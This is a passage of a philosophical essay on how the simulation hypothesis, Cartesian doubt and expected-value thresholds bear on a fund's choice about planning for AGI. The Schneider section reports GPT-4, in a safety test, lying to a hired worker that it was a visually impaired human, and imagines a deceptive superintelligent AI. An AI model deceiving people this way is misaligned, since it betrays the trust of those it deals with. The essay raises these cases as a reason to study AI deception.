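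Brian Tomasik tried to work out how much less. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *How the Simulation Argument Dampens Future Fanaticism* (2016), he addresses people who think that the far future is so vast that almost nothing else matters. He points out that if many simulated copies of a person exist, they all think alike and so make the same decisions. When that person helps someone alive today, all the copies do the same in their own worlds. When the person works for the far future, the work pays off only in the original world, because most simulations stop too early. His ratio of the value of long-term to short-term work is

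L/S = (T × D) / (E/N + F)

T is how much more it matters to influence a given amount of future experience than the same amount of present experience, since future minds might feel things much more intensely. Tomasik sets it at 10,000. D, which he sets at 1/1,000, allows for the difficulty of influencing the far future. E/N is the amount of experience on Earth over the next century or two, divided by the amount that an average civilisation would create after spreading into space. He thinks this may be less than 10⁻³⁰. F is the share of that later experience that takes place in simulations of planets in our position, which he guesses is one in a million.

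If nobody ever ran such simulations, F would be zero, and long-term work would be about 10³¹ times as valuable as short-term work. With Tomasik's value for F, it is about 10⁷ times as valuable, so simulations reduce the advantage of long-term work by a factor of 10²⁴ but do not eliminate it. The reduction is large even for someone who doubts the simulation hypothesis. On Tomasik's approximation, a person who gave simulations on this scale only a 1% chance would get a ratio of about 10⁹.

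Tomasik makes clear that he invented these inputs, and says that different ones could bring the ratio below 1. His value for D now looks out of date. He set it so low partly because generations might pass before AGI arrived, during which other people could undo whatever his readers achieved. If AGI arrives within ten years or so, people working today have more influence over what follows. Raising D to 1/100 would raise the ratio to about 10⁸.

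Preparing for AGI is also now partly short-term work. Tomasik counts the next century or two as the short term. If AGI arrives by 2036, most of its effects on people alive now, including lost jobs and new treatments, will fall well within that period. Anyone who accepts his argument should discount the benefits of AGI research to people in the year 5000, but has no reason to discount the benefits to people in 2040 unless the simulation stops before then.

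Bostrom thinks Hanson's considerations may be sound, but that they are weak and that other considerations partly outweigh them. He advises people who may be in a simulation to do roughly what they would do anyway, including brushing their teeth and being kind to other people and animals.

### When the discount changes the order of programmes

A discount that multiplies all long-run benefits by the same amount cannot change which long-run programme is best. It can only make near-term work look better by comparison. As an invented example, suppose a foundation gives the simulation hypothesis a 25% probability and has three proposals of equal cost. The first would make AGI safer, with all its benefits coming after AGI arrives. The second would restore exhausted soils over several decades, producing 72 units of benefit before AGI and 40 after. The third would treat crop diseases this year.

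| Programme | No simulation discount | Simulations stop before any long-run benefit | Simulations stop when AGI arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making AGI safer | 120 | 90 | 90 |
| Restoring soils | 112 | 84 | 102 |
| Treating crop diseases now | 95 | 95 | 95 |

If simulations stop before any long-run benefit arrives, both long-run programmes keep 75% of their value. The AGI programme still ranks above the soil programme, but the option of treating crop diseases now moves from last place to first. If simulations stop when AGI arrives, the soil programme loses only a quarter of its later benefits, so its value is 72 + 30 = 102, and it overtakes the AGI programme. Any other project whose benefits come only after AGI, such as a seed bank for the twenty-third century, would lose the same share of its value as the AGI programme.

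Simulations might stop at about that point because a simulated world with AGI might need too much computing power to keep running, for the reason Bostrom gives. But simulators might also be particularly interested in the arrival of AGI. Tomasik expects many simulations of the period just before a civilisation spreads into space, because so much depends on what happens then, and there could be many simulations of the years in which a civilisation builds AGI for the same reason. Simulators with this interest would probably let the simulation run past AGI's arrival to see the results. The programme to make AGI safer would then keep some of its benefits even in simulated worlds, and its work would be repeated in every copy.

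Hanson also writes that if our descendants like to simulate pivotal events, people should think it more likely that they are living through one. He advises them to try to take part, because simulators are more likely to keep someone who matters to the story. A researcher who took this seriously might leave soil science to help build AGI or prepare for it, though the same short paper also gives a reason to care less about AGI's consequences.

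*A testable framework for AI alignment* (2026) compares our world to the simulations where engineers train robots for work outside them. If our world has a similar purpose, the simulators might care more about how people handle AGI than about whether our world continues afterwards.

Even a harsh assumption does not change the crop-disease fund's choice between data for machines and training for pathologists. Suppose there is a 25% chance that we live in a simulation, and that every simulation stops the moment AGI arrives. The planner who put the chance of AGI by 2036 at 76% should then put the chance that it arrives and the world carries on at 57%. The training is worthwhile in the 24% of cases where AGI does not arrive. It also does some good in the 19% where the simulation stops, and counting those cases in full brings the total to 43% at most. If each programme is equally valuable when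 its premise holds, this planner still chooses the data. The planner who began at 9% falls to about 7% and still chooses the training.

### Greene on simulations that end the world

Research might also cause a simulation to stop. Greene (2018), in *The Termination Risks of Simulation Science*, argues that running ancestor simulations could lead our simulators to shut us down. Every computation inside a simulation runs on the simulators' computers, so if the people in a simulation build simulations, whose inhabitants build more, the demand for computing grows without limit. Programmers today usually terminate a runaway program. The simulators could instead alter our minds or our physics so that we never build simulations, but that would make our world less useful for studying their own history.

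Greene's main example is Margaret, a computer scientist who writes a program to run millions of simulations of her own past. To prevent endless nesting, the program terminates any simulation in which the simulated Margaret decides to run simulations herself. Once the program is ready, Margaret has to decide whether to run it. Greene gives running it a value of 1 if she is the original Margaret and −1 if she is simulated, since she would then be terminated, and gives not running it a value of 0. If p is her credence that she is simulated, given that she decides to run the program, the expected value of running it is

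(1 − p) × 1 + p × (−1) = 1 − 2p

Simulated Margarets have the same reasons as the original and will probably decide the same way. So if she decides to run the program, she should think that millions of simulated Margarets exist and that she is almost certainly one of them. That puts p close to 1 and the expected value close to −1, so she should not run it.

This calculation treats her decision as evidence about whether she is in a simulation. Some philosophers object that a decision should be judged only by what it causes, and deciding to run the program doesn't cause her to have been simulated all along. On their approach, her reasoning may never settle, because running the program looks more dangerous as she becomes surer that she will run it, then safer again if that leads her to decide against it. Greene thinks running it is irrational either way.

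The stakes are less balanced when a whole world is at risk. Suppose the end of our world would be a thousand times as bad as ancestor simulations would be good. If p is the probability that running them would end our world, the expected value is 1 − 1,001p, and running them is a mistake if p is more than about 0.1%. Greene compares this to the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva. Physicists concluded that its collisions posed no threat, but if they had found even a 0.001% chance that it would destroy the Earth, the benefits would have had to be extreme for the work to continue.

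In *Simulations and Catastrophic Risks*, Saad (2023) estimates that if nothing halts technological progress in the next century, there is about a 60% chance that large simulations containing conscious minds will become feasible. If they do, he estimates about a 60% chance that people will deliberately run them on a large scale.

Greene does not extend the warning about ancestor simulations to AGI in general. A huge computer that proves theorems needs a limited and in principle predictable amount of computation, whereas ancestor simulations can multiply without end. The warning also need not rule out a method of AI safety research that Saad describes, in which developers test a powerful system in a simulated environment before releasing it, because that environment does not have to contain a civilisation that could build its own simulations. If AGI is built, somebody will have to decide whether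 it may run ancestor simulations, and Greene's argument is a reason to decide before then.

It is unclear how much weight this reason deserves, since Greene admits to extrapolating from today's programming habits to beings about whom we know nothing. The same method can also support the opposite policy. Simulators might be most interested in how civilisations come to build simulations, and might shut down those that hold back, much as Hanson suggests that they might drop people who bore them. A rule against any experiment with more than a tiny chance of ending the world then gives no guidance, because refusing to run the experiment might also end the world. Greene's argument also weakens the hypothesis it starts from. If advanced civilisations reason as Margaret should, few of them will run ancestor simulations, Bostrom's second alternative will be true, and we are probably not in a simulation.

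### Could a simulated person be conscious?

Peter Godfrey-Smith, a philosopher at the University of Sydney, does not take seriously the idea that we live in a simulation. In *Simulation Scenarios and Philosophy* (2023), he asks why anyone would simulate our whole world. He argues that a scientist could learn a good deal from a simulation of a small area over a short time, and that simulating all the suffering in the world for recreation would be sadistic.

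His deeper doubt is about substrate independence. He suspects that conscious experience depends partly on large-scale electrical rhythms in the brain, in which ions move back and forth across the membranes of nerve cells. A computer could simulate these rhythms without having any. *Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice* (2026) makes the same point with more familiar examples: a simulated kidney does not filter blood, and a simulated storm does not make the computer wet.

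Chalmers (2024), in *Taking the simulation hypothesis seriously*, replies that the parts of a computer affect one another, so a simulation can have the same pattern of causes as a brain and not merely describe it. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) grants that a film of a brain is not conscious, but denies that this tells us anything about a machine whose parts interact as a brain's do. Godfrey-Smith also objected to calling simulations "perfect", since tiny differences in timing are still differences. Chalmers answers that brains are noisy and cannot depend on exact timing, and that a simulated person has to be like a human being in general, not identical to a particular one.

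The two philosophers also disagree about the probabilities. Chalmers suggests that even a sceptic should allow a 10% chance that conscious, human-like simulations are possible and a 10% chance that somebody creates many of them. Multiplying these gives a 1% chance that most people like us are simulated, which he thinks is enough to take seriously. Godfrey-Smith (2024), in *Simulation Scenarios*, accepts the first estimate but puts the second far below 1%, because somebody would have to create many billions of people in enough detail to include all their experiences, such as hot showers and skateboard crashes.

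His 10% is unusually low. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey of 67 experts, found a median estimate of 90% for the chance that a computer could have any subjective experience. That claim was easier to agree with, because the experience didn't have to be like a human's, but this is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

Godfrey-Smith's doubts reduce the simulation discount but do little to reduce the chance of AGI, because AGI does not have to be conscious. If machines can do intellectual work but cannot have experiences, then AGI may well arrive, and since we do have experiences, we are not running on a computer. With a 1% credence that we are in a simulation, instead of 25%, the discount would lower the largest figure in the foundation's table only from 120 to about 119, and the order of the programmes would stay the same.

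Godfrey-Smith thinks that people who do put the chance at 25% should let it change decisions whose results they will never see, such as voting, writing a will, or giving money to protect places they will never visit. Funding long-term research is a decision of this kind, since funders rarely live to learn whether it worked. Someone who puts the chance that high and plans exactly as before should be able to explain why.

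### Does the argument undermine its own evidence?

Evidence from inside a simulation may be a poor guide to what lies outside it. Bostrom's estimates of computing power come from physics and engineering in our world. If our world is a simulation, those estimates may not apply to the computers that run it.

Bostrom answers that at least one of his three alternatives is true whether or not we are in a simulation. If we are, then simulations evidently exist, and the third alternative is true. If we are not, our evidence about computing is sound, and his original reasoning shows that at least one of the three is true.

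This defends the claim that one of the three alternatives holds, but it gives less support to the simulation hypothesis. The second case assumes that we are not in a simulation, so it can't be a reason to think that we are. Anyone who reaches the hypothesis from ordinary science has to keep trusting what science implies about future computers while giving up the equally ordinary belief that we live before those computers exist. There is some reason to treat the two beliefs differently, because people in a faithful simulation would be right about what computers can do and wrong only about their own place in history. But this assumes that the simulation is faithful, which we can't establish from our evidence.

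Godfrey-Smith thinks that someone who seriously suspects they are in a simulation should also doubt their memory and background knowledge, because hidden agents who can run a whole world could invent its inhabitants' memories. Chalmers disagrees because he thinks most beliefs in an ordinary simulation would be true. On his view, a simulated table is still a table, though it is made of computation, and a simulated physicist can still discover the regularities of the simulated world. A simulation would therefore threaten knowledge much less than Descartes' deceiving demon would.

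If Chalmers is right, the crop-disease fund can still trust what its scientists know about fungi, whatever fungi are ultimately made of. But that knowledge is no help in working out why the simulators made our world or when they would stop it, and Hanson's, Tomasik's and Greene's conclusions all depend on guesses about one or the other. Godfrey-Smith also argues that if we doubt our background knowledge, we lose whatever basis we had for guessing what simulators want. Some of the guesses favour work that produces results before AGI, and some favour work on AGI itself. The directors have no evidence for preferring one guess to another, but they do have evidence about how fast AI is improving and how long it takes to train a plant pathologist.

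## Does Cartesian doubt give a reason against planning for AGI?

Descartes invented the deceiving demon while trying to find out whether anything is certain. At the start of his *Meditations on First Philosophy* (1641), he writes that he had believed many false things since childhood and had built other beliefs on them. He therefore decided to discard all his opinions, once in his life, and begin again. His method, called Cartesian doubt, was to treat any belief he had the slightest reason to doubt as if he knew it to be false. Examining every belief separately would have taken forever, so he looked for reasons to doubt their sources.

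Descartes began with the senses, which sometimes mislead people about small or distant things. It seemed harder to doubt that he was sitting by the fire in a dressing gown, but he had often dreamt such scenes while undressed in bed, and he could find no certain sign that he was awake. Dreaming gave him no reason to doubt arithmetic, since two and three make five even in a dream. But an all-powerful God could perhaps make him go wrong every time he added them. Descartes did not want to accuse God of this, so he imagined a powerful and cunning demon who faked the sky, the earth and his own body. Philosophers use the term "sceptical scenarios" for situations like these, in which most of our beliefs about the world would be false.

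Descartes counted a conviction as knowledge only if it rested on a reason so strong that no stronger reason could ever shake it, according to a 1640 letter quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Descartes' Epistemology*. He denied that an atheist could know in this sense that the angles of a triangle add up to two right angles, because an atheist cannot rule out being deceived about things that seem obvious. He thought he could recover most of his beliefs by proving that a good God exists and would not deceive him. Without that proof, nobody can meet his standard for knowing that wheat exists, or that AGI is possible.

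### Two arguments from the lack of certainty

Some people argue that nobody should plan on AGI because nobody can be certain it is possible. Others argue that everybody should plan on it because nobody can be certain it is impossible. Both premises are true by Descartes' standard of certainty, but the arguments reach opposite conclusions, so the reasoning they share must be flawed.

The mistake is to infer how likely AGI is from a lack of certainty about it. Someone who is uncertain about a claim should not have a credence of exactly 0 or 1, but could have any credence in between. A person who gives AGI a 0.001% chance is uncertain about it, and so is a person who gives it 99.9%. The first argument relies on the unstated assumption that the chance is too low to plan on, and the second on the unstated assumption that it is high enough.

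The first argument also counts against the alternatives to planning for AGI. The crop-disease fund's training programme is worthwhile mainly if AGI does not arrive, and nobody can be certain of that either. If an uncertain premise were enough to disqualify a plan, the directors would have to reject both programmes. They could not justify leaving the money in the bank either, because they cannot be certain that the bank will survive. The second argument would commit them to far too much. Nobody can be certain that a new fungus will not destroy the world's wheat, rice or bananas, so by this reasoning everybody should plan on losing all three.

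People who use the second argument may mean that AGI would matter so much that even a small chance of it is worth preparing for. That is a better argument, but it requires estimates of the chance and the stakes, and Cartesian doubt doesn't provide either.

### What Descartes did while he doubted

Descartes did not use his doubt to make decisions. In the *Meditations* he says that his old opinions are still "highly probable", and that it is much more reasonable to believe them than to deny them. He pretended they were false only to counteract the force of habit, and he thought he could safely take the doubt too far because "the end I now seek is not action but knowledge". In the *Principles of Philosophy* (1644), he says that people should not apply general doubt to everyday life, because the opportunity to act would often pass before they had resolved their doubts.

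Part Three of Descartes's *Discourse on the Method of Rightly Conducting the Reason* (1637), the book that contains his two tests for machines, had already set out a provisional code of conduct for living with doubt. One of its rules is to act on the most probable opinion when the truth cannot be found, and to follow it as firmly as if it were certain. Descartes compares this to what travellers lost in a forest should do. They should walk in as straight a line as they can, even if they chose the direction by chance, because they will probably end up somewhere better than the middle of the forest. If they wander from side to side they may never get out, and if they stay put they certainly won't. Similarly, if no opinion seems more probable than another, a person should choose one anyway and treat it as true for practical purposes.

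This is very close to what Cohen called acceptance three and a half centuries later, and it is good advice for the fund. If the directors paid for data one year and training the next, they might end up with an incomplete data collection and pathologists who are only partly trained.

However, the directors can see every year what new AI systems can do, whereas the travellers learn nothing as they walk. Descartes told travellers not to turn aside "for slight reasons", which allows them to turn for good ones. He also avoided promises that would limit his freedom, because he expected his judgement to improve and might come to disapprove of what he had promised. A fund that followed his example would choose one programme and persist with it, but would not commit all ten years' money at the start.

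A more serious problem is that acting on the most probable opinion ignores the stakes. Bratman's planner budgeted for improbably high prices to avoid running out of money. Under Descartes' rule, a planner who gives AGI a 9% chance of arriving by 2036 would act as if it would not arrive by then. That would be a mistake if preparing for it took few resources and being unprepared would be disastrous.

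### Is 1% a reasonable amount of doubt?

Descartes could keep his doubts from affecting his actions because the doubts did not have to be at all likely. In *1% Skepticism* (2015), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argues that sceptical scenarios are probable enough to be worth considering. His credence in all of them combined is about 1%, though he would accept anything around 0.1% to 1%, give or take a factor of ten.

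His first reason is that people often dream. As he sits in his office, the scene looks detailed and stable, printed words stay where they are, and it hurts when he pinches himself. He favours the theory that dreams consist of sketchy images, which would mean that he is awake, but some leading researchers think that dreams can feel just like waking life. He gives a 20% chance that he is wrong about dreams in general and, if he is, a 20% chance that he often dreams of ordinary scenes like this one, which makes a 4% chance overall that such dreams are common for him. The chance that he is dreaming at this moment is much lower, but he doesn't see how someone who accepts the 4% could be 99.999% sure of being awake, so he settles on about 99.9%.

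He gives about another 0.1% to the possibility that he is in a simulation so small or short-lived that most of his beliefs are false. He gives a further 0.1% to cosmic possibilities, such as being a brain that formed by chance out of scattered matter, with false memories, and will soon fall apart. He also reserves a little credence for scenarios he has overlooked. But he gives less than 0.0001% to the idea that aliens put his brain in a vat last night, because nothing else he believes suggests it. He needs some positive reason to take a scenario seriously, beyond being unable to rule it out.

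One objection is that these doubts undermine their own evidence, since someone who is dreaming may only be dreaming that there is research on dreams. Schwitzgebel answers by imagining a person who knows the outside world only through video feeds, and who sees on them evidence that the feeds are unreliable. This person would be foolish to dismiss the evidence because it comes from an unreliable source and go on trusting the feeds completely. He accepts that a firm belief in one particular scenario would be unstable on such evidence, but a small credence spread over several scenarios would not be.

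Schwitzgebel's figure for small simulations could even be too low. Chalmers thinks that if we are in a simulation, it is probably a large one. Even if there were a million simulations of one person for every simulation of billions, the large ones would contain about a thousand times as many people. He also doubts that anyone could simulate a single city convincingly, because its residents travel and make video calls, and the simulation would have to include most of the people they talk to. But he allows about a 10% chance that a simulation would be small. Since he gives the simulation hypothesis a 25% chance, this implies about a 2.5% chance that we are in a small simulation, which is more than Schwitzgebel gives to all sceptical scenarios together.

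A doubt of 1% makes little difference to a forecast of AGI. In a sceptical scenario the evidence about AI might be worthless, so the chance of AGI by 2036 could be anything from 0 to 100%. Even so, the confident planner's estimate of 76% would stay between 75% and 76%, and the doubtful planner's 9% between 9% and 10%. With a doubt of 10%, the top of Schwitzgebel's range, the first estimate could be anywhere from 68% to 78% and the second from 8% to 18%, so the planners would still be far apart.

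### Which decisions should change?

Schwitzgebel thinks a little doubt should sometimes affect what people do, and gives an example from his own life. He was walking across an empty campus and had just been reading about people who dream that they have woken up. He put the chance that he was dreaming at about 0.3%, spread his arms and leapt, in case he could fly. He later valued flying in a dream at 100 and a failed leap while awake at −0.1, and gave himself a 50% chance of flying if he was dreaming. On these figures, the leap had an expected value of about +0.05, compared with −0.003 for walking on. It was worth trying only because a failed leap would do him so little harm. If someone had been watching and embarrassment had made a failed leap twice as bad, at −0.2, he should have kept walking.

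In another case he was in his garden, unable to decide between pulling up weeds and reading a book by Jorge Luis Borges. He valued each at 3, but most of the benefit of weeding would come later. Allowing a 1% chance of a sceptical scenario, and a 50% chance that in that case the later benefits would never come, lowered the value of reading to 2.995 and of weeding to 2.980. Because the two options had been equal, this doubt was enough to decide the choice, and he read the book.

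His doubt made no difference when he was on an aeroplane descending through fog. He put the chance of a fatal crash at about one in a million, and he thought he was at least ten times more likely to die that day because his world was a short simulation. But nothing he could do in his seat would improve his chances in either case.

The aeroplane case suggests a general reply to anyone who uses Cartesian doubt against a plan. If actions have no predictable effects in a sceptical scenario, then every plan has the same expected value there. Call that value k, let p be the probability of the scenario, and let A and B be the values of two plans in the ordinary world. The difference between their expected values is

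(1 − p)A + pk − [(1 − p)B + pk] = (1 − p)(A − B)

The scenario affects both plans equally, so it shrinks the difference between them but cannot change which plan is better. If A is ahead by 10 in the ordinary world, a 1% doubt reduces its lead to 9.9, and a 90% doubt reduces it to 1.

A scenario does not cancel if it favours some plans over others. Suppose the crop-disease fund has a third option, to spend all its money on treating this season's outbreaks. The invented values in the first column of the table already allow for the chance of AGI. The other columns show how two kinds of doubt change them, assuming k is 0.

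| Programme | No sceptical doubt | 1% chance that no action has predictable effects | 1% chance that the world ends after this harvest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting data for machines | 100 | 99.0 | 99.0 |
| Treating this season's outbreaks | 99.5 | 98.5 | 99.5 |
| Training plant pathologists | 90 | 89.1 | 89.1 |

If nothing the fund does has predictable effects, the ranking of its options stays the same. If there is a 1% chance that the world will end after the harvest, treating this season's outbreaks can move into first place, because it keeps its full value while the slower programmes lose 1% of theirs. This happens only if the options were almost equal to begin with. The doubt gives no reason to prefer training to data, since both take years to produce results. A 1% doubt is therefore a very slight reason to prefer quick results, whether or not they relate to AGI.

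The cancelling argument therefore works best for scenarios we know nothing about. Schwitzgebel had a reason to leap because he knew that he could sometimes fly in dreams, but nobody has comparable knowledge of what a demon would do.

Someone could argue that very large stakes are another exception, because even a tiny chance that a demon will torture everyone for 10⁵⁰ lifetimes if people build AGI outweighs everything else. Schwitzgebel gives three reasons to ignore a similar case, in which a being might reward him with 10⁵⁰ lifetimes of pleasure for weeding. For every such being, he can imagine another that punishes what the first rewards, and he has no reason to think either is more likely. A pleasure that lasts 10²⁰ times as long may not be 10²⁰ times as good. He is also averse to losses, so he would not give up something he almost certainly has for a minute chance of an enormous gain.

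The first reason is the most convincing, because a demon who punishes people for failing to build AGI is just as easy to imagine. Aversion to loss is the weakest, since it describes his own attitude to risk, which other people may not share. None of these reasons supports ignoring AGI itself. Schwitzgebel suggests he might disregard any outcome with a probability below about 1 in 10³⁰, but even the doubtful planner gives AGI a 9% chance. There is also evidence about what AGI would do, so its good and bad effects do not cancel merely because people can imagine both.

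### How the simulation argument differs

In his simulation argument, Bostrom accepts ordinary science and asks what it implies about future computers. Unlike Descartes, he does not ask for proof that the external world exists, though Descartes' dream and Bostrom's simulation are easy to confuse because in both the world is not what it seems. In his 2025 FAQ, Bostrom says his purpose is to show that we have empirical reasons to believe at least one of his three alternatives is true. He writes that if he had shown only that a tiny fraction of people like us are simulated, we could perhaps not be completely certain that we are not among them, but this would not be very interesting.

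Evidence can change the probability that we are in a simulation. Bostrom gives the example of discovering a danger that destroys practically every advanced civilisation. This would make it less likely that anyone survives to run simulations, and so less likely that we are in one. No discovery could count against Descartes' demon in the same way, because the demon could have faked it. A planner who gives less weight to future benefits because we might be in a simulation can reasonably revise that discount as evidence comes in, but has no such discount to revise in the case of the demon.

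### Schneider's deceptive AI

In *Illusory world skepticism*, Susan Schneider (2024) combines the two ideas by replacing the demon with an imagined superintelligent AI called Pandora. Pandora creates a simulated world with false laws of nature, a false history and an invented religion, and fills it with deceptive AIs. Schneider accepts Chalmers' view that simulated objects are real, but argues that a world can be real and still be designed to deceive the people in it.

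To show that this is more than a story, she assumes that the simulation argument is correct and asks who would run a simulation of our world. She cites an estimate that the oldest civilisations in the universe could be between 1.7 and 8 billion years old. She suspects that the most advanced are superintelligent AIs, because machines are easier to copy, improve and back up than brains. She argues that such an AI might well be deceptive, since developers already struggle to explain what their systems do and to make them behave as intended. In one safety test, OpenAI's GPT-4 hired a person online to solve a puzzle designed to keep out machines. When the person asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 replied that it was a human with a visual impairment.

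Schneider concludes that if we are in a simulation, there is a real chance that it is deceptive, though perhaps less than 10%. If we multiply 10% by Chalmers' 25% for the simulation hypothesis, we get a 2.5% chance that we live in a deceptive simulation. With Godfrey-Smith's much lower estimate for the hypothesis, the chance is below 0.1%.

Chalmers replies that an AI can intend to deceive us without succeeding, since he thinks most of our beliefs would still be true in a simulation. Even Pandora's "false" laws would be the true laws of the simulated world. He agrees that an AI could deceive us about many particular matters, as people already do, but he doesn't clearly see how it could deceive us about everything. He adds that an AI able to simulate a universe would be far more advanced than today's systems and might not share their faults. This is a fair criticism of Schneider's evidence,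 because we can infer very little from GPT-4's lie about the motives of a machine billions of years old.

Her argument gives the crop-disease fund no reason to change its plans. An AI that wanted to mislead us about AGI could either fake or hide signs that AGI was close, and we have no idea which it would prefer, so the two possibilities cancel out. Particular deceptions, such as a company exaggerating what its system can do, are a more practical worry. But these don't require a simulation, and the directors can guard against them by testing the system on new outbreaks.

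There is evidence that AI systems sometimes deceive people. If more capable systems are likely to do the same, that is a good reason to study deception in the systems companies are building now, and it would be just as good a reason if we knew we were not in a simulation.

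## How likely must AGI be before it should change what is researched?

People who accept that AGI is uncertain can still argue that even a small chance of it is worth preparing for, because it would matter so much. The simplest version is a wager in which people who prepare for AGI gain enormously if it arrives and lose nothing if it never does. On this argument, they should prepare as long as AGI is possible at all.

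Blaise Pascal, the seventeenth-century French mathematician, made a similar argument for believing in God. He wrote that someone who bets that God exists wins everything if they are right and loses nothing if they are wrong. The wager about AGI fails because people who prepare for AGI usually lose something if it doesn't come.

### What the wager leaves out

Suppose the crop-disease fund pays for the data collection and AGI does not arrive in time. Most of the records go unread. The fund has no money left to train pathologists, and farmers lose harvests that those pathologists would have saved. Economists call this loss an opportunity cost, the value of the best alternative given up. Time has an opportunity cost too, because a young scientist who spends five years preparing samples for a machine can't spend those years learning to diagnose diseases in the field.

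The wager commits the fund to far more plans than it can afford, as does the argument that everybody should plan on AGI because nobody can be certain it is impossible. A sceptic can also reverse the wager and argue that the fund has nothing to lose by ignoring AGI, because if AGI arrives, it will deal with crop disease whatever the fund did beforehand, and if it doesn't, farmers will badly need pathologists. This assumes that early records would be worthless to AGI, but an AGI built in 2035 could not take samples from an outbreak in 2027.

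### Working out the threshold

To compare the two possible mistakes, let p be the chance that AGI arrives early enough to matter. Let B be the amount by which planning for AGI does better than the rival plan if AGI arrives, and C the amount by which it does worse if AGI doesn't. The expected advantage of planning for AGI is

pB − (1 − p)C

and this is positive when

p > C / (B + C)

The fraction on the right is the threshold probability. Above it, planning for AGI has the higher expected value.

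The fund's directors could measure B and C in millions of tonnes of crops saved. Suppose that the data collection would save 20 million tonnes more than the training if AGI arrives in time, and 1 million tonnes less if it doesn't. The threshold is then 1/21, or about 4.8%. The confident planner, who gives AGI a 76% chance by 2036, expects the data collection to save about 15 million tonnes more than the training. The doubtful planner, at 9%, expects it to save about 0.9 million tonnes more. Both should fund the data collection because both probabilities are above the threshold, even though one is more than eight times the other.

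Other values of B and C give different answers:

| Gain if AGI arrives (B) | Loss if it doesn't (C) | Threshold | Planner at 76% | Planner at 9% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 4.8% | Data | Data |
| 5 | 1 | 16.7% | Data | Training |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | Data | Training |
| 1 | 4 | 80% | Training | Training |

The directors may therefore learn more from studying B and C than from another argument about AGI. B is smaller if AGI could quickly gather equally good data itself, or if farmers would still want trained pathologists to check its advice. C is smaller if AI systems well short of AGI can use the records, which seems likely. If the records would do more good than the training even without AGI, the fund should collect them however likely its directors think AGI is.

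The formula also gives equal weight to a tonne lost and a tonne gained. If the losses would fall on farmers who are close to hunger, the directors might count each lost tonne three times. That would raise C to 3 and the threshold to 3/23, or about 13%. The doubtful planner should then choose the training.

The wager amounts to setting C at zero. The threshold is then also zero, so any chance of AGI is enough. This is the only case in which a proof that AGI is possible would settle the choice. Such a proof shows that p is above zero but not how far above, because p also depends on all the steps between a possible technology and a finished one. Even a belief that AGI is inevitable would not be enough without a date. Tech Brew (2025) reported a survey in which 51% of AI researchers said that AI research will inevitably lead to AGI and 24% disagreed. The question gave no date, so the fund can't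 tell from the answers whether AGI will arrive by 2036.

### Chappell's argument from a 1% chance

The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell (2026), in *The Basic Argument for AI Safety*, argues that a very low credence is enough to justify research into the risks of superintelligence. He was addressing other philosophers who confidently dismiss those risks. He wanted to know whether they think there is no real risk or think that people should ignore it, and he finds both positions unreasonable. His argument has four premises:

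1. People will develop superintelligence sooner or later. Nothing rules it out in principle, and nobody should assume that politics or society will automatically prevent it.
2. Nobody can be confident that it is more than ten years away. Reasonable uncertainty leaves at least a 1% chance that it will arrive within five.
3. The stakes are so high that nobody can be confident that humanity would survive for long afterwards.
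4. People should not neglect credible near-term risks of extinction or of losing power over their own future. Such risks call for urgent investigation and for spending on precautions.

He concludes that the risk from AI calls for both. He leaves open what form the precautions should take. His argument doesn't depend on a sudden jump in what AI can do, because he thinks people could also lose power gradually.

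Chappell does not use the threshold formula, but the formula shows what his 1% requires. The threshold is 1% when B is 99 times C, so a $1 billion research programme would have to prevent more than $99 billion of losses if superintelligence arrived within the decade. Suppose superintelligence might cause a catastrophe costing $100 trillion, roughly a year's output of the world economy and far less bad than extinction. A programme that lowered the chance of this by a tenth of a percentage point would prevent an expected loss of $100 billion, just enough to meet the requirement. Chappell's conclusion therefore requires the research to do only a little good.

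In the online discussion of the post, one AI researcher objected that superintelligence could come in any of a great many decades, so the chance for any particular decade starts far below 1%. The researcher saw little evidence to raise that estimate, because language models cannot identify which abilities they lack and then learn them efficiently. Early progress has misled people before. In 1843 Ada Lovelace warned against exaggerated ideas of what Babbage's Analytical Engine could do, and the first general-purpose electronic computer came about a hundred years later.

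Chappell replied that superintelligence is much more likely to arrive in a decade when AI has just surprised almost everyone, and when a fair number of experts think that further progress of the same kind could produce it, than in other decades. He accepted that Lovelace should probably have been about 99% sure that progress would soon meet an obstacle, but that still leaves a 1% chance of success, which is enough for his argument.

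Chappell's argument is stronger. Spreading the probability evenly over all future decades makes sense only for someone who knows nothing about this decade, and the results of 2026 have made his 1% look very cautious. Another participant showed that it is hard to justify a figure far below 1% even without such evidence. Someone who gives AGI a 25% chance within a hundred years, spread evenly, has to give it 2.5% for the next ten. Dividing that by five to allow for an unpromising start still leaves 0.5%.

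The critic's other two objections would apply even if the 1% figure were right. One is that the problem is not neglected, because AI companies, universities and some governments already spend a great deal on it. The other is that research can't make progress on it, because nobody can study the safety of a technology that does not exist, or regulate it without banning AI research altogether.

Both objections are about B. If other funders have already paid for the best projects, the next million dollars will achieve less, so B is lower for a new funder. This may be a good reason for a particular donor to give elsewhere, but it doesn't show that the research is unnecessary, because the argument depends on other people continuing to do the research. One participant in the discussion, who gives to animal welfare, took roughly this position. They thought society should probably spend something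 on the chance of AGI within ten years, but did not know how much of a charitable donor's money should go to it.

The objection that research can't make progress would be decisive if true, because B would be zero and the threshold would be 100%. Chappell said he didn't know enough about safety research to answer it. The objection would have been reasonable in 1990, when nothing resembling AGI existed. Researchers can now experiment on systems from which AGI may well develop, and they have already caught some of these systems deceiving people.

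### Should the research wait?

Someone who accepts that AGI is likely enough to matter may still prefer to start work on it later. Waiting has option value because it lets planners decide when they know more. The essay *Shouldn’t we spend money on AGI safety, just in case?* makes a case for waiting. Its author thinks that dangerous AGI is highly unlikely within ten years and would for now spend no more than a few million dollars, on academic research that starts from scratch and asks what kind of technology might lead to AGI, whether anyone can predict when, and whether it would be dangerous. Funders would then spend more if evidence of danger accumulated.

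The essay compares this to asteroid defence, where the largest project is NASA's NEO Surveyor, a space telescope that will look for threatening asteroids. It also imagines people in the 1890s who correctly feared that someone would one day build bombs able to destroy a city, and that the bombs might go off by accident. Since they knew none of the physics, they could have done almost nothing to prevent this. The essay suggests that by the 1940s people could do perhaps millions of times more. If AGI is decades away, a dollar spent on safety later may likewise achieve far more than one spent today.

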